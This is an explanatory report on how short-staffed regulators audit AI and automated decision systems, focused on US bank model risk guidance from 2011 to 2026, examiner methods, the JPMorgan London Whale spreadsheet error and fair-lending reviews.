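# How Regulators with Few Technical Staff Audit AI Systems

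## What an audit of an AI system is, and why regulators struggle to carry one out

In an audit of an AI system, someone independent checks the system, or the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Banks, insurers, employers and online platforms use automated decision systems, which are software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or money using fixed rules, statistics or machine learning. Public regulators have to check that these systems comply with the law, but they did not build them, and many regulators employ few people who could examine how one works.

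Suppose someone applies for a loan online, a model turns their income, debts and payment history into a score, and the bank declines because the score falls below a cutoff. The applicant complains to the bank's regulator, where the complaint goes to an official trained as a lawyer or accountant. The official can check a fair amount without reading any code. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons, so the official can compare the stated reasons with the file. The official can also ask who approved the model, when it was last tested and on which borrowers, and can request a year of decisions and count them. The official will find it much harder to establish whether the score was right, or whether the model treats similar applicants alike.

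A similar real case involved loans that were granted too easily. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises member-owned lenders, had faulted a credit union over an AI-driven program that approved loans instantly, without traditional steps such as verifying income. The NCUA objected to the credit union's governance, reporting and risk mitigation. A supervisor can establish problems in all three from documents and interviews, without working out how many of the loans were bad.

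### Audits, examinations and evaluations

People use the word "audit" loosely. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment, typically of compliance with preset standards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a check of a system's results after its release, and uses "assurance", a term from accounting, for work that also covers how a firm built the system. Regulators tend to say "audit" for both.

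In an examination, a regulator inspects a firm it supervises, using its legal powers to demand documents, data and interviews. An examination may include an audit, but it can also be exploratory. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined about 30 investment advisers on their use of AI, mainly to pick out candidates for closer inspection and to learn about the industry. Officials told GAO that most of the advisers had no comprehensive policies on AI and that several had misrepresented their use of it.

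An evaluation tests what a system does, without the stated criteria, independence rules and formal conclusion of an audit. A bank evaluates its credit model when it runs the model on last year's applicants to see how well the scores predict repayment. The same test can serve as evidence in an audit if an independent person compares the result with a criterion set in advance and signs the conclusion.

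Checks also differ by who makes them. In a first-party check, the firm that built or uses the system checks it. In a second-party check, a customer checks a supplier, as when a bank tests a credit model it wants to buy. In a third-party audit, a body that neither built nor uses the system checks it. That body may be the regulator or a private auditor whose report the regulator relies on. The European Union's AI Act allows for private auditors. Member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones, before they go on the market.

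Internal auditors can see more of an AI system but have a greater conflict of interest than external auditors, who may never get the data. Verma and colleagues add that firms rarely share the results of internal audits, which is part of why the public gives those audits little credit. The distinction between internal and external auditors can also be unclear. Kim and colleagues count as third-party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on a report would want a more independent auditor.

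### What the evidence can prove

Process evidence shows how a firm builds, checks and governs a system. It includes policies, minutes and validation reports, which record the firm's own checks that a model works as expected and that its limits are known. This evidence can prove whether the firm did what it was supposed to do. If nobody tested the credit model before launch, the missing report is itself a finding, and a lawyer can make it. But a complete file does not prove that the model works, because the bank may have tested it carefully on the wrong borrowers.

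Outcome evidence covers what the system did, such as its decisions, error rates and test results. It can prove that something went wrong in the cases examined, but it is less useful for explaining why or predicting what will happen after the next update. A small sample can also miss a great deal. If a model wrongly refuses one in every hundred loan applicants and an official pulls 50 files at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrongful refusal is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. It takes roughly 300 files to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Even then, the official has to recognise a wrongful refusal, which is difficult in lending. A person who was refused a loan never had the chance to repay it, so the bank's records hold nothing that would show the model was wrong.

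Kim and colleagues call the two kinds of evidence "complementary but incomplete". Their method uses both. The assessor interviews the people responsible at each stage of a system's life, then examines the data, models and experimental results. They acknowledge that they have not shown that good process causes good outcomes. They treat this as a widely accepted premise, and say that testing it would need long studies across many fields. Much supervision relies on the same premise.

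Officials without technical training have a reason to rely on process, since they can read it. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a similar habit in American courts, where generalist judges review the work of expert agencies. Caputo argues that the law came over time to substitute "procedural proxies for substantive review". Justice John Paul Stevens put it more simply during deliberations over a case about emissions rules: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The parallel is loose, because judges reviewing agencies have a different job from supervisors inspecting banks, but the temptation to rely on process looks much the same.

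### How far an auditor can see

Auditors can have different levels of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, which is enough to submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in postcode and see whether the answers differ. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the internals, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the intermediate calculations, and can try to trace what affected a particular score. Levels of access between these two are also useful. For example, a bank might share its logs, its training data, or raw scores as well as yes-or-no answers, or it might let the auditor run the model on applicants the auditor chooses.

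More access helps only an auditor who can use it. The weights of a simple scoring formula may fit on a page, and an official could follow them with some help, but a large neural network has billions of unlabelled weights. Researchers have begun to test by experiment how much an auditor gains from extra access.

A regulator can also lack the legal authority to audit a system. Credit unions buy AI systems from outside suppliers because they typically lack the resources to build them. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can ask a credit union how it manages its supplier, but unlike the federal bank regulators, it has no power to examine the services the supplier provides. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress consider granting the NCUA this power, but as of February 2025 Congress had not granted it.

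Poor records are a more ordinary problem. Verma and colleagues note that developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and nobody enforces clear requirements for it as health regulators do in their field. An auditor with a full legal right to see a developer's records may therefore find that few exist.

### What a sound audit needs

Access is one of five things an auditor needs. The others are criteria, independence, competence and some consequence if the system fails.

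An audit needs criteria first because without them two competent people can disagree about the same data. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind it replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for either group. Both statements could be true, and which of them mattered depended on a definition of fairness that nobody had settled beforehand.

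Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, base their conditions for an audit on aerospace, where audits are long established. They ask for independent external auditors, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault. The last condition is easy to overlook. A credit model can score well in testing while the bank's software feeds it out-of-date incomes, or while loan officers accept its refusals without reading them. Testing the model alone would catch neither problem. Davis and colleagues point to a study that claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the accuracy of the models inside them.

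US bank regulators and Kim and colleagues both call for competent reviewers whose findings have consequences. The regulators ask for "effective challenge" inside the firm, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. For audits by outsiders, Kim and colleagues want trained and accredited auditors and a plan for what follows the audit, such as disclosure. They also observe that AI audits rarely lead to anyone being held to account.

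Published work on AI audits falls well short of these conditions. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, nearly all from database searches in November 2024, and kept the 58 in which the audit covered how the parts of a system work together, not just the model. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or sketched an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, from accuracy to trust. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than audit.

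That finding applies only to part of the research literature. The searches favoured academic outlets and included only documents in English, so the review would miss most of what regulators and private auditors do without publishing. Only about one document in twenty concerned finance. Still, a regulator looking for a tested method to adopt would have found few in this literature.

### The shortage of people

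On paper, a regulator is well placed to meet several of the five conditions, because it is independent of the firm, can usually compel access and can impose consequences. Competence is harder to achieve, and US agencies have recently been losing staff of every kind. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, shrank by 20 per cent in 2025, from over 6,300 employees to just over 5,000, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). Another 17 per cent of the remaining staff were eligible to retire in 2026, and new examiners take three years to train. The FDIC maintains that it has enough examiners to meet its legal duties, though it has also cut how often it examines most mid-sized banks for compliance with consumer law. The National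 Credit Union Administration (NCUA) cut its staff by 23 per cent, according to RegReport's *Memo* (2026).

These figures cover all staff, not just engineers. Counts of engineers are hard to find, partly because the agencies have not kept them. FedScoop reported that a GAO review some years ago found that US financial regulators did not regularly collect data on their staff's skills in financial technology, including machine learning. The regulators have since offered training and set up working groups on AI. Industry representatives worry that inexperienced supervisors who don't understand a system may burden firms with unnecessary examinations.

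European regulators report similar strain. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it. In February 2026, several of them told a parliamentary committee that their resources limit what they can oversee, Computer Weekly reported. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has taken on duties under the AI Act but describes its resources as limited "relative to its growing workload", according to MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026).

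Regulators cope in five main ways, often in combination. They can rely on the firm's own controls and spend their time checking that those controls are real. They can standardise the questions, so that an examiner with no background in statistics can ask every firm the same things and compare the answers. They can hire specialists, permanently or for a single inspection. They can delegate the work to private auditors, whom the audited firm usually pays. Or several agencies can share a public body of experts. Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches* describes a similar arrangement, in which the CNIL has joined France's cybersecurity agency, a national research institute and a government data science unit in a project to test whether AI models process personal data.

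## Bank model risk guidance in the United States, 2011 to 2026

US bank regulators rely heavily on banks' own controls to check the models used to approve loans and measure risk. Each bank tests its own models, a process known as validation, and the regulator judges whether the bank did it well. Examiners read the validation reports, question the people who wrote them and find out what the bank did about any faults. They do not usually rebuild a model or run it on fresh data.

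Relying on banks to validate their own models suits a regulator with few engineers. A large bank may use hundreds of models, and it already employs the specialists who understand them. A regulator that tested every model itself would need a comparable staff. The drawback is that if the bank's validators miss an error, an examiner who reads their report will probably miss it too.

For 15 years, the main statement of the arrangement was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known by its Federal Reserve letter number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of many banks, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC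 as Bulletin 2026-13.

In 2011 the agencies described model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. For example, a credit model may contain a mistake, or a bank may apply a sound model built for car loans to mortgages. The harms they listed included damage to the bank's reputation. In 2026 they narrowed the definition to "adverse financial consequences", so the harm to an applicant whom a model wrongly refuses counts only if it costs the bank money. The applicant must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination in lending.

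### What counts as a model

Under the 2011 guidance, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be based partly or wholly on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. In 2026 the agencies restricted the term to "complex" methods and dropped the word "mathematical". They also excluded simple arithmetic, such as the sums in a spreadsheet, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use.

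A score that a bank derives from the records of past borrowers is a model under either definition. A program that refuses everyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income is probably not a model under the 2026 definition, although the refusal is just as final for the applicant. If the bank chose 40 per cent after a statistical study of defaults, someone could argue that the rule has a theory behind it and is therefore a model. The bank is the first to decide whether a rule counts as a model, and an examiner who looks only at the bank's list of models may never see the rules it left off.

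### How closely a bank should check each model

The agencies have never expected banks to check every model equally closely. In 2011 they said that a bank with few, low-stakes models might need only a simpler approach. The 2026 guidance is more specific about how to rank models.

A bank first assesses a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limitations. It then considers exposure, which is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output. The bank can often measure this by the size of a portfolio. It also considers purpose, and generally ranks a model that helps it meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks above one that does neither. Exposure and purpose determine the model's materiality, and overall model risk depends on both materiality and inherent risk.

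Suppose two banks buy the same scoring formula, and one uses it for $50 million of store-card lending while the other uses it for $20 billion of mortgages. The inherent risk is much the same, but the second bank has far more reason to check the formula. A neural network that picks which customers get a marketing email might have high inherent risk but low materiality. Banks should also assess their models as a group, since several that share the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

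A bank may do little more with a model it considers immaterial than keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. An examiner without statistical training can check some of the bank's materiality rankings, for instance by comparing the stated size of a portfolio with the accounts. But dollars are a poor measure of how many people a model affects, since $50 million of store-card lending could be 100,000 customers owing $500 each.

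### Effective challenge

In 2011 the agencies said that effective challenge, the critical review of models inside a bank, depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A reviewer lacks the incentive if their bonus depends on the model's launch, the competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and the influence if the head of lending ignores their report. The 2026 guidance largely keeps this idea but replaces incentives with independence.

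The two versions differ more on who should review models. The 2011 guidance said that staff who had not built or used the model, and had no stake in the result, should generally validate it. Developers and users could do some of the work if an independent party reviewed that work critically and did more checks. In 2026 the agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still want validators to be independent enough to stay objective.

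This change has some merit, because a separate validation department can approve whatever it receives, while two good statisticians in a small bank might check each other's work properly. But any examiner can read an organisation chart, whereas judging whether a review was rigorous requires knowing what a rigorous review of that kind of model looks like. The change therefore increases the demand on the technical staff whom regulators find hardest to recruit.

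### The three parts of validation

The first part of validation checks conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design makes sense. Validators review the choice of method, variables and data, and the evidence for each. If a credit model gives weight to the kind of phone an applicant uses, they should ask why that would predict repayment and whether the pattern will last. In 2011 the agencies wanted such choices to be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. In 2026 they accepted that examining the theory may be less practical for some models. A bank can instead compare the model with others or use measures of interpretability, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output.

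Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still suits the conditions it is used in. A bank that built its model on customers who came into branches may later start lending through an app, where applicants are younger and fraud is more common. The model's scores may then be less reliable, even though the model has not changed. The 2011 guidance directed banks to review each model at least once a year. The 2026 guidance sets no interval, and the frequency depends on the model, the data and the stakes.

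Outcomes analysis is the part of validation that compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, in which the bank runs the comparison on a period it did not use to build the model. Outcomes analysis is the part most likely to show that a model that looks good on paper predicts poorly. It can be slow. If a model predicts defaults within 12 months, the bank has to wait a year to check it on the loans it makes today.

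### A worked example with defaults

A model might predict that 2 per cent of borrowers will default within a year. If a bank makes 10,000 loans, it expects 200 defaults, but a year later it might count 260.

Some difference between predicted and actual defaults is normal even if the model is right. If each borrower defaults or repays independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), which is 14. The bank has 60 more defaults than the model predicted, or about 4.3 standard deviations. If the model were correct, a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 years of lending, so a validator would conclude that the model underestimates risk.

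That conclusion assumes that borrowers default independently, but many of them get into difficulty together when a large employer closes or interest rates rise. Suppose the default rate is 1.5 per cent in good years and 2.5 per cent in bad years, and the two are equally common. The model's 2 per cent is then exactly right on average, but in a bad year the bank should expect 250 defaults, and 260 would not be unusual.

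If r is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the standard deviation becomes 14 × √(1 + 9,999r), so even a very small r can change the result substantially.

| Correlation between two defaults (r) | Chance that a borrower defaults, given that another has | Standard deviation of total defaults | Distance of 260 from the expected 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 14 | 4.3 standard deviations |
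| 0.001 | 2.1% | 46 | 1.3 standard deviations |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 141 | 0.4 standard deviations |

With a correlation of 0.001, one borrower's default raises the chance of another's from 2.0 to only 2.1 per cent. Few people would notice such a weak link in a loan file, but it makes a default rate that seemed to be overwhelming evidence against the model fairly ordinary for a single year. At that correlation, increasing the number of loans from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard deviation of the default rate only from about 0.46 to 0.44 percentage points. The bank learns more from additional years of data, especially if they include a recession.

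With a single year of results, a validator can still check whether the extra defaults are concentrated in one group, such as self-employed borrowers. If they are, the model may be estimating that group's risk poorly. The bank can also compare its defaults with those of other lenders. If theirs rose by about 30 per cent as well, the economy is the more likely cause.

A bank can blame the economy for almost any model's errors. One protection is to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable. The 2011 guidance referred to "predetermined thresholds of acceptability", and the 2026 version also mentions established thresholds. Suppose the bank's policy was to investigate whenever defaults exceeded the prediction by 25 per cent, and the 260 actual defaults exceeded it by 30 per cent. An examiner who cannot derive the standard deviation can still find out when the bank set the threshold, who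 was told about the breach and what they did.

### Records and bought-in models

A bank cannot validate models it has lost track of. In 2011 the agencies told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The 2026 guidance describes an inventory as common industry practice and leaves out retired models. An examiner investigating old loan refusals, however, might want to know which model the bank used.

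The agencies also relaxed their guidance on documentation. The 2011 version called for enough detail that "parties unfamiliar with a model", such as examiners, could understand how it worked, its limitations and its main assumptions. The 2026 version calls for "adequate" documentation and mentions its use in keeping operations going and tracking repairs, but omits the test of whether someone unfamiliar with the model could understand it.

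Many banks buy models from outside suppliers, who may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies expected banks to validate these models in 2011 and still do. A bank should find out what it can about the design and development data, then monitor the model on its own customers. The final part of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says a bank should also document and justify any customisation. Outcomes analysis is especially useful for these models because a bank can compare a supplier's scores with its own borrowers' repayments without seeing any code. But the bank may learn much less about why the scores were wrong.

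In September 2026 the three agencies and the NCUA also proposed new guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 guidance uses gentler language throughout. In 2011 the agencies repeatedly told banks what they "should" do, but in 2026 they preferred phrases like "sound practice involves" and used "should" only once, in a footnote. The 2026 guidance also does not mention senior management or boards of directors, although the 2011 guidance made boards responsible for keeping model risk within their tolerance.

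The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, but a smaller bank may still find it relevant if it has many complex models or does things that community banks traditionally do not. The 2011 guidance applied to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity.

The agencies also stated that a bank's failure to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Criticism is a supervisor's usual way of telling a bank to fix a problem before it becomes a legal matter. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The principle was not entirely new, as the footnote also cites general rules on the role of guidance that the agencies had adopted by 2021. Still, an examiner who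 finds that a bank never validated a major model now has to explain why that is unsafe or unlawful, not just that it departs from the guidance.

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or other content, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take a series of actions with tools and limited human direction. The agencies' reason was that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of machine learning remain in scope. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover.

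The guidance can cover one model used in a decision and exclude another. A bank might use a language model to read applicants' bank statements and estimate their income, then feed that figure into a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model. Anyone validating the credit model properly would still have to check the quality of its inputs, so the language model might get some scrutiny indirectly. If a language model recommended the decision directly, it might get no scrutiny under this guidance.

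The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to address the gap by issuing a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December 2026. They had already consulted the industry in 2021 through the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, but that was before most banks had any experience of generative AI. Separately, the OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of advanced and agentic AI.

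In the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded two of its examiners' own references, the model risk booklet in its examination handbook and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The credit scoring guidance surely needed replacing after 29 years. But the new guidance is short and general, and a generalist examiner who has to inspect a credit scoring model may want something more detailed to work from.

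### The arguments for and against the change

Banks wanted relief from the 2011 guidance, though perhaps less than they got. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, told the White House science office in October 2025 that clarifying the guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI. It complained that the agencies had not meaningfully updated the text in nearly 15 years. But it also called the guidance "an effective foundation" for managing model risk, including as banks adopted AI. These comments support clarifying the text more strongly than they support removing the threat of criticism.

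Smaller banks had a better argument about cost, because a community bank with a few purchased models gains little from procedures designed for a bank with hundreds. The 2011 guidance already allowed for this difference, but it seems not to have done so clearly enough, since in 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

A third argument is that caution about models can also do harm. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June 2026 opinion article in American Banker, contrasts the old guidance, which was aimed at the risk of bad models, with the new, which takes account of the risk of not using models at all. The text gives some support to that reading, since the agencies call continued use of models essential to banks' competitiveness. The argument is persuasive in lending, where a bank that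 delays a good credit model goes on relying on loan officers, whose judgement may be worse and whom nobody validates. The article also defends footnote 3, arguing that generative and agentic AI are changing too fast for a fixed framework.

But the speed of change is also a reason for wanting guidance. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agents. A bank with a strong risk department can probably extend its existing controls. Trouble is more likely at a bank with a weak one, where the examiner has the least to cite. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is less worried, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to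 make sure these systems operate safely.

The loss of supervisory criticism is the more serious objection because it also affects ordinary models. Examiners can point to a missing validation report before anyone loses money, but an unsafe practice is harder to establish, and they may hesitate until losses occur. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism in general, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

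Neither the guidance nor the OCC's bulletin gives figures for what validation costs banks or how many errors it catches, so it is hard to say who is right about the balance. If the agencies collect such figures during examinations, publishing them would help answer the question.

Britain and Canada have taken a broader view of what needs checking. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, issued five principles on model risk in 2023, aimed mainly at banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Their definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, and the regulator expects a named senior manager to be responsible for the bank's model risk framework. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised guideline in September 2025 that takes effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as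 banks and explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods as models. Under this guideline, a Canadian bank that used a language model to assess loans would have to manage it as a model, while an American bank could keep such a system outside its model risk programme. The Canadian bank's validators would still have to work out how to test the system.

### JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default. Traders in London, one of whom the press named the London Whale, had built up an enormous position for the bank's chief investment office. A faulty risk model contributed to the loss. The case is a useful test of the arrangement because the 2011 guidance was in force and the bank had its own validators. But it is only one case, and it became famous because of the loss. Banks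 have little reason to publicise errors that their validators catch.

The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. At the 95 per cent level, losses should exceed VaR on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the investment office was over its VaR limit under the existing model. At the end of that month the bank's Model Review Group approved a new model, which produced a much lower VaR.

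The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to another by hand. According to the bank's own report, quoted in the New Statesman (2013), the Model Review Group discovered after the losses that nobody had automated this process, and it found several errors. The worst was in a formula for the relative change in a rate, where the change was divided by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average.

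If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the relative change should be 9.5 per cent. The spreadsheet divided by the sum, 210, which gives 4.8 per cent. The sum is always twice the average, so the formula halved every change it processed and made the market look half as volatile as it was. The bank's investigators concluded that the error had probably lowered VaR, but they could not say exactly how much.

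In April 2012 JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the investment office in the first quarter. In May, after going back to the old model, it revised the figure to $129 million, nearly double. The spreadsheet error may not account for the whole difference, since the two models also worked differently.

The bank's investigators could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, so the common account, that validators approved a spreadsheet with a mistake in it, may be right but is unconfirmed. Either the reviewers missed the error in January, or someone introduced it later and nobody was checking the spreadsheet well enough to notice. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet snags* (2013) points out that users can add errors as a spreadsheet circulates through a company, and the copying and pasting in this case would have given them plenty of opportunities. Validation failed either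 way, because the 2011 guidance called for monitoring after approval as well as review before it.

Effective challenge was weak too. The bank's investigators reported that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. They also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the investment office was pressing for approval. The bank had a review group separate from the traders, as the 2011 guidance envisaged, but it didn't help much. The agencies could cite this to defend their 2026 position that rigour matters more than structure.

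The OCC had received warnings too, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The bank told the OCC in January 2012 about the breached limit and the new model that would reduce VaR, but the OCC did not follow up. It also failed to notice when the bank stopped sending regular reports on the investment office. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the OCC asked questions, accepted the bank's reassurances and at first considered the matter closed. The subcommittee also blamed the bank for leaving important information out of what it gave the OCC. In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to improve its risk controls, including its management of models, and that September it fined the bank $300 million.

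Finding the faulty formula would have required access to the spreadsheets and patient checking. But an examiner needs no mathematics to be suspicious when a trading office exceeds its risk limit and then gets a new model that sharply reduces its measured risk. The OCC could have asked who had wanted the new model and why the old one was wrong, and asked to see both models' results side by side for a few months.

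Outcomes analysis might have caught the problem fairly quickly. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the error cut VaR exactly in half, losses would exceed a 95 per cent VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20. The bank should then expect about four breaches in 20 trading days, while a correct model would produce four or more less than 2 per cent of the time. As with the loan defaults, that figure needs caution because bad days in markets tend to cluster, but four breaches in a month would still have been a good reason to check the spreadsheet for errors.

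JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still be a model under the 2026 definition because it applied statistical theory to market data. The faulty step, however, was only a subtraction and a division in a spreadsheet. In 2011 the agencies said that banks should validate all components of a model, including its processing. The 2026 guidance has no equivalent sentence, and a hurried validator could read its exclusion of simple spreadsheet arithmetic as permission to skip that step.

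## How bank examiners inspect models, and their 2026 methods for generative and agentic AI

An examiner who reads a bank's validation report has to decide how much to trust it. The OCC has more than 2,500 examiners, who supervise about 1,000 banks and check much else besides models. Most are generalists trained in accounting, credit or compliance. The OCC also employs economists who join examinations when a model needs testing, but they cannot go to every bank.

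Model examinations vary by bank and examination team, but they usually follow a similar sequence. Suppose the OCC is examining a mid-sized national bank that began using a machine-learning model to approve personal loans 18 months ago.

### Planning the examination

Federal law requires an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. No team can cover everything in one visit, so the examiner in charge first decides what to prioritize. A generalist can do most of this scoping from the bank's regular financial filings, customer complaints and the findings of the last examination. If personal lending has tripled and complaints about refusals have doubled since the bank began using the new model, the model belongs in the scope. A specialist can advise on how long testing will take.

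The team then sends the bank a letter requesting documents and data. For a lending model, these would normally include the model inventory, the validation and monitoring reports, the minutes of the meeting that approved the model, and a data file with one row for each application. A generalist can adapt a standard letter for the documents, but a specialist should write the data request, because small omissions cause trouble later. If the letter asks only for loans the bank made, the file will contain no refusals. If it doesn't ask for the model's version number, the team won't be able to tell which version refused a particular applicant.

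When the inventory arrives, the examiner compares it with records that other departments keep for their own purposes. The accounts department has invoices from software suppliers, and loan officers know what appears on their screens. If the bank pays a supplier $400,000 a year for "decision services" and the inventory lists nothing from that supplier, the examiner should ask why. This is ordinary audit work, and a generalist may well do it better than a statistician. The specialist can help if the bank argues that the software is not a model.

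The team can examine only a few models closely. Size, recent changes, complaints and overdue validations are good reasons to choose a model, and a generalist can weigh them. It also makes sense to pick one or two from the bottom of the bank's risk ranking, because otherwise nobody outside the bank checks whether the ranking is right. A specialist might add a model whose method they know to be fragile.

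### Checking the bank's evidence

A generalist can learn from the validation report on the personal loan model who wrote it, whom they report to, what they tested, which faults they found and whether anyone fixed them. But a reader without statistical training will miss some serious errors. Suppose the developers trained the model on past loans and included the number of phone calls each borrower had received from the bank. The collections department calls borrowers who fall behind, so this variable predicts default very well in testing, but it is useless for new applicants, who have had no such calls. A specialist would probably notice the variable quickly, but a generalist might see only the high accuracy figure.

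Examiners can separately ask the people who built the model, validated it and use it the same questions. A generalist can ask the validator for an example of a model they sent back, or ask a loan officer what happens when they disagree with a score. If the developer says that officers review every refusal and the officers say they never do, the examiner has a finding without any mathematics. Technical answers are harder to judge, and a specialist needs to be present for them because someone who does not know the method may mistake a confident explanation for a correct one.

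The examiners also read a sample of loan files to check whether the model received the right information and how the bank used its output. They compare the income on an applicant's payslip with the income in the data file, and the reasons in the refusal letter with those the system recorded. A random sample will contain few unusual cases, so the team should sample those separately. For example, if loan officers overrule the model on 4 per cent of applications, 50 random files will include about two of those decisions. Once a specialist has designed the samples, a generalist can read the files.

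Finally, the team may re-run some of the bank's tests. For example, it can choose 20 old applications and watch the bank's staff score them again. If a conventional model produces different scores from those on file, someone has changed the model or the data, and the bank should be able to show who did so and when. A generalist can supervise this check and recompute some monitoring statistics.

Many lenders use the population stability index, which measures how much current applicants differ from the people whose records the lender used to build the model. For each band of scores, e is the share of applicants the lender expected and a is the actual share. The index is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) across the bands.

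| Score band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |

The total is about 0.11. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed and one above 0.25 means a serious shift, so this result calls for a closer look. An examiner can check the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, but needs a specialist to judge whether the model still works for the larger group of low-scoring applicants, or to run the model on new data.

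### From findings to follow-up

Examiners put their findings in writing after discussing them with the bank's managers, who may correct factual errors. The agencies call a formal demand for correction a "matter requiring attention". The bank must commit to a remedy, and examiners later check that it is in place and works. If the remedy is missing or does not work, the agency can escalate to an enforcement action, such as a formal order.

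A generalist can write most findings and confirm that the bank has hired a validator or completed its model inventory. If the fault is in the model itself, a specialist has to explain it precisely enough for the bank to fix it, then test the repair. By the time the repair is ready to test, the specialist may be busy at another bank.

### Fair-lending methods

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers all kinds of credit. Examiners can look for discrimination by comparing individual files or analysing many decisions statistically.

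Federal agencies published joint procedures for comparing loan applicants' files in 2009. Examiners concentrate on borderline cases, because almost any lender will approve the strongest applicants and refuse the weakest. They might start with a Black applicant whom the bank refused a mortgage because debt payments took up 42 per cent of the applicant's income, then look for white applicants with equal or worse finances whom the bank approved. If they find any, they ask the bank to explain the difference, and it may have a good reason, such as a larger down payment. A patient generalist can do all of this, and may notice things that a database would not show, such as a loan officer who helped one applicant explain a late payment but not another.

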